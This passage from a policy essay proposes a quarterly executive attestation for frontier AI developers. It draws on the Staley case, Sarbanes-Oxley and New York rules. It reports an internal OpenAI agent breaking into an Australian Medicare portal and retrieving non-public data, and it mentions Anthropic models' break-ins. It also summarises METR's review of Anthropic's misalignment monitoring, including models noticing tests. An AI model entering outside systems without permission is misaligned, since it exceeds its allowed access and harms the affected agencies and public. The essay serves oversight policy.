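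The other case concerned Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays. In 2019 the bank told the FCA in a letter that Staley was not close to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and that their last contact came well before Staley joined the bank. Staley had not drafted the letter but had approved it. The FCA found that both statements were misleading and that he had been reckless in approving them. In June 2025 a tribunal upheld his ban from senior roles in finance and set his fine at about £1.1 million. The case suggests that a regulator can hold a chief executive responsible for a letter drafted by lawyers if the rule covers recklessness and the executive personally knows the facts.

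In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed changes meant to halve the regime's administrative burden, partly by requiring advance approval for fewer jobs and simplifying the checks on junior staff. The proposals kept the named duties and the reasonable-steps test, which are the parts most worth copying in an AI law.

### A sample attestation

The following draft combines these designs. It would go to a government regulator every quarter, with its annexes unredacted.

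> I am the chief executive of [company]. For the quarter ending [date], I attest that:
>
> 1. **Tests.** Annex A lists every test for dangerous abilities or misaligned behavior that the company ran on its frontier models, including models that only its own staff use, with every result. I have read the summary and the five most worrying results in full.
> 2. **Findings.** Company staff must tell me within three days of any finding above the thresholds in Annex B. Annex C lists each such finding, with the dates when staff made it, when I learned of it, and when the company told the authorities affected.
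> 3. **Search.** Annex D describes which records the company searched for such findings, how it searched them, and which it did not search.
> 4. **Judgment.** I judge the risk of catastrophic harm from these models over the next six months to be [level]. Annex E gives my reasons, the strongest evidence I know of against them, and any disagreement from staff or outside reviewers.
> 5. **Exceptions.** I cannot confirm the following parts of this statement, for these reasons: [list]. The company will correct each by [date].

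Clause 1 attests to facts, and clauses 2 and 3 attest to processes. Clause 4 states a belief and its basis, though giving the basis would be optional under *Omnicare*. Clause 5 serves the same purpose as New York's acknowledgment but appears on the same page as the other clauses, so a company can admit one failure without declaring itself noncompliant.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk claim

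Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report's argument rests on a chain of likelihood judgments, such as that the models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". It also lists limitations, including that models may notice more often than Anthropic believes that they are being tested.

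In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples in the private version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report.

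If Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed the sample attestation in August, the word "low" in clause 4 would not have exposed him to liability, because the reviewers agreed with it and nothing suggests he didn't believe it. A law that required only that word would not have changed what Anthropic disclosed.

The rest of the form would have required more of him. He would have needed to know about the monitoring examples. Annex E would have had to include them as evidence against his view and mention METR's earlier criticisms. These included a May review, which found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low (METR, 2026). If a draft had stated that the company's monitoring would reliably catch a misaligned model, he should have refused to sign it or listed it under clause 5. The October review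 would have gone into the next quarter's annex.

The main gain would have been in who saw the evidence. METR saw the private report because Anthropic agreed to show it, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Anthropic made no redactions that time, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company later removed a majority of the evidence METR's evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's reason, that the details could help other developers move faster, is a respectable argument against publication but a much weaker one against a confidential filing with a government that can keep secrets.

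### The Medicare breach

On June 18, 2026 (June 19 in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards broke into a statistics portal while researching medical spending and retrieved public and non-public data. The portal is run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurer Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what followed, based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. On September 10, the company emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the email about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

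About 55 of the 84 days between the breach and the email passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and 29 passed afterwards. These two delays need different remedies.

Suppose OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the sample attestation at the end of July for the quarter ending in June. Annex C would not have mentioned Medicare, and he would have been telling the truth. But clause 3 would have required him to say that the company had not finished searching its agents' past runs. A regulator who read that could have asked when it would finish. Under the incentive model, a penalty for a careless search would have given Altman a reason to ask the same question before he signed.

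The next signature would have been due in October, too late to speed up an email sent in September. The law would therefore need a deadline for urgent notices as well as a quarterly form. New York's cybersecurity rule allows 72 hours, according to the compliance vendor ComplianceForge. Under that limit, counting from August 12, Australia would have been told by August 15, 26 days earlier than it was. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI says it wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A short deadline for an incomplete notice would have removed that reason for waiting.

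The October form would still have mattered, because Annex C would have shown the 29 days and the date Altman learned of the breach. Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, met Altman earlier in September and said that Altman did not mention it. If nobody had told Altman by then, the three-day rule in clause 2 had failed, and he could not have signed without listing an exception. If he already knew, he would have had to record an embarrassing date, which would have given him a fairly good reason to raise the breach at the meeting.

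The thresholds in Annex B would decide whether any of this applied. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, and the breach was not catastrophic. A form limited to catastrophic risk, the focus of the existing state laws, might have let the company leave it out. The thresholds should therefore cover any entry by a model into an outside system without permission. The form should also require the company to reach a named official at the affected agency and get a reply, since part of the delay came from the Australian side.

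### Who signs, how often and at what risk

The chief executive should sign because they can delay a launch and pay for more tests. The head of safety should also sign, because they are more likely to know when Annex A is incomplete. New York applies the same principle by pairing the top executive with the security chief, which prevents either from saying that the other was handling the matter.

Few developers seem ready for this. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic documented anything like an executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. They scored published documents from 2025, so some companies may do more than they wrote down or have improved since. Without internal auditors, a chief executive who wants to know whether clause 2 is true has to ask the managers who might have withheld a finding. A law could sensibly require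 these functions a year before it requires the signature.

Annual signing would be too infrequent for models that companies replace within months. Quarterly signing seems about right for clauses 2 to 5, with clause 1 also due before each release and before staff first use a powerful model internally. Signing could become routine, as it may have in the trial with government contractors. Asking the signer to choose and read the five worst results would make it somewhat harder to sign without thinking.

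The penalties should differ by clause, because an officer controls a search much more than a forecast.

| Part of the attestation | What would make it a crime | What would bring a civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and findings | Knowing that an entry is false or missing | Carelessness in checking them |
| Search and reporting to the chief executive | Knowing that the description is false | Failing to take reasonable steps to make the system work |
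| Judgment of risk | Not holding the stated view | Leaving out known evidence against it |

The table includes no penalty for an honest judgment that turns out to be wrong. It also doesn't make carelessness a crime, since doing so could deter careful candidates from taking the job. The civil penalties give executives a reason to look for problems, provided that executives are personally liable for them and the company may not reimburse them.

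An officer who lists a failure under clause 5 also needs some protection in return. American companies that had admitted weak controls did worse after a restatement than those that had not, and an AI law without leniency would probably have the same result. The law could rule out personal civil penalties for any failure that the signer lists promptly and the company fixes on time, while keeping deliberate concealment and harm to outsiders punishable.

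People below the signers need protection as well. Staley himself was the first executive fined under the British regime. In 2018 the two regulators fined him about £642,000 over his attempts to identify the author of an anonymous letter. An AI law should let staff send findings directly to the regulator, and should bar a company from punishing a head of safety who refuses to sign. It could also require the company to report the refusal and the officer's reasons. American securities rules already require something similar when a public company's auditor resigns or is dismissed. The company must disclose the change within four business days, along with any recent disagreements about the accounts.

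### Objections

Lawyers will certainly draft the form, and the most practical objection is that they will drain it of content. The annexes limit this risk, because it is hard to be vague in a list of test runs and dates, but clause 4 is still vulnerable. In a letter to Congress, for example, Anthropic attributed its models' break-ins to a misconfigured test and denied that they were evidence of misaligned goals. The company later walked this back, and Mowshowitz reports that Amodei agreed it could have been handled better. A careful lawyer could defend almost any sentence of that kind as interpretation. The requirement to set out contrary evidence is the best available remedy, but it will work only if the regulator employs people who can tell when the evidence is thin.

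Others may worry that executives will become less frank in public. If a chief executive signs a judgment of "low" and then tells an interviewer that AI might destroy humanity, a prosecutor could offer the interview as proof of insincerity. Executives are already cautious here. So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, complains that Amodei changed the subject when an interviewer asked in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. Partly for this reason, the sample's judgment covers named models over six months. An executive can honestly think that today's models are safe and that those of 2030 are terrifying. Some loss of frankness would remain, particularly in internal messages. If the law had to drop one clause to reduce it, clause 4 would be the best choice, because it is the hardest to enforce and the other four contain most of the information.

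One objection is that American executives would bear a risk that their foreign competitors do not. Sarbanes-Oxley faced the same complaint and applied its certifications to foreign companies that list their shares in the United States. An AI law could similarly cover any developer that sells its models to American customers, but it could not reach a foreign laboratory that only posts a model online for anyone to download. Cotra argues that safety standards will eventually have to apply uniformly across the industry, including internationally, but an attestation would burden developers far less than the slower development that such standards might demand. A developer with nothing alarming to report would lose some staff time each quarter. A developer with something alarming to report might lose weeks to a rival, but its government would also most want to know in that case.
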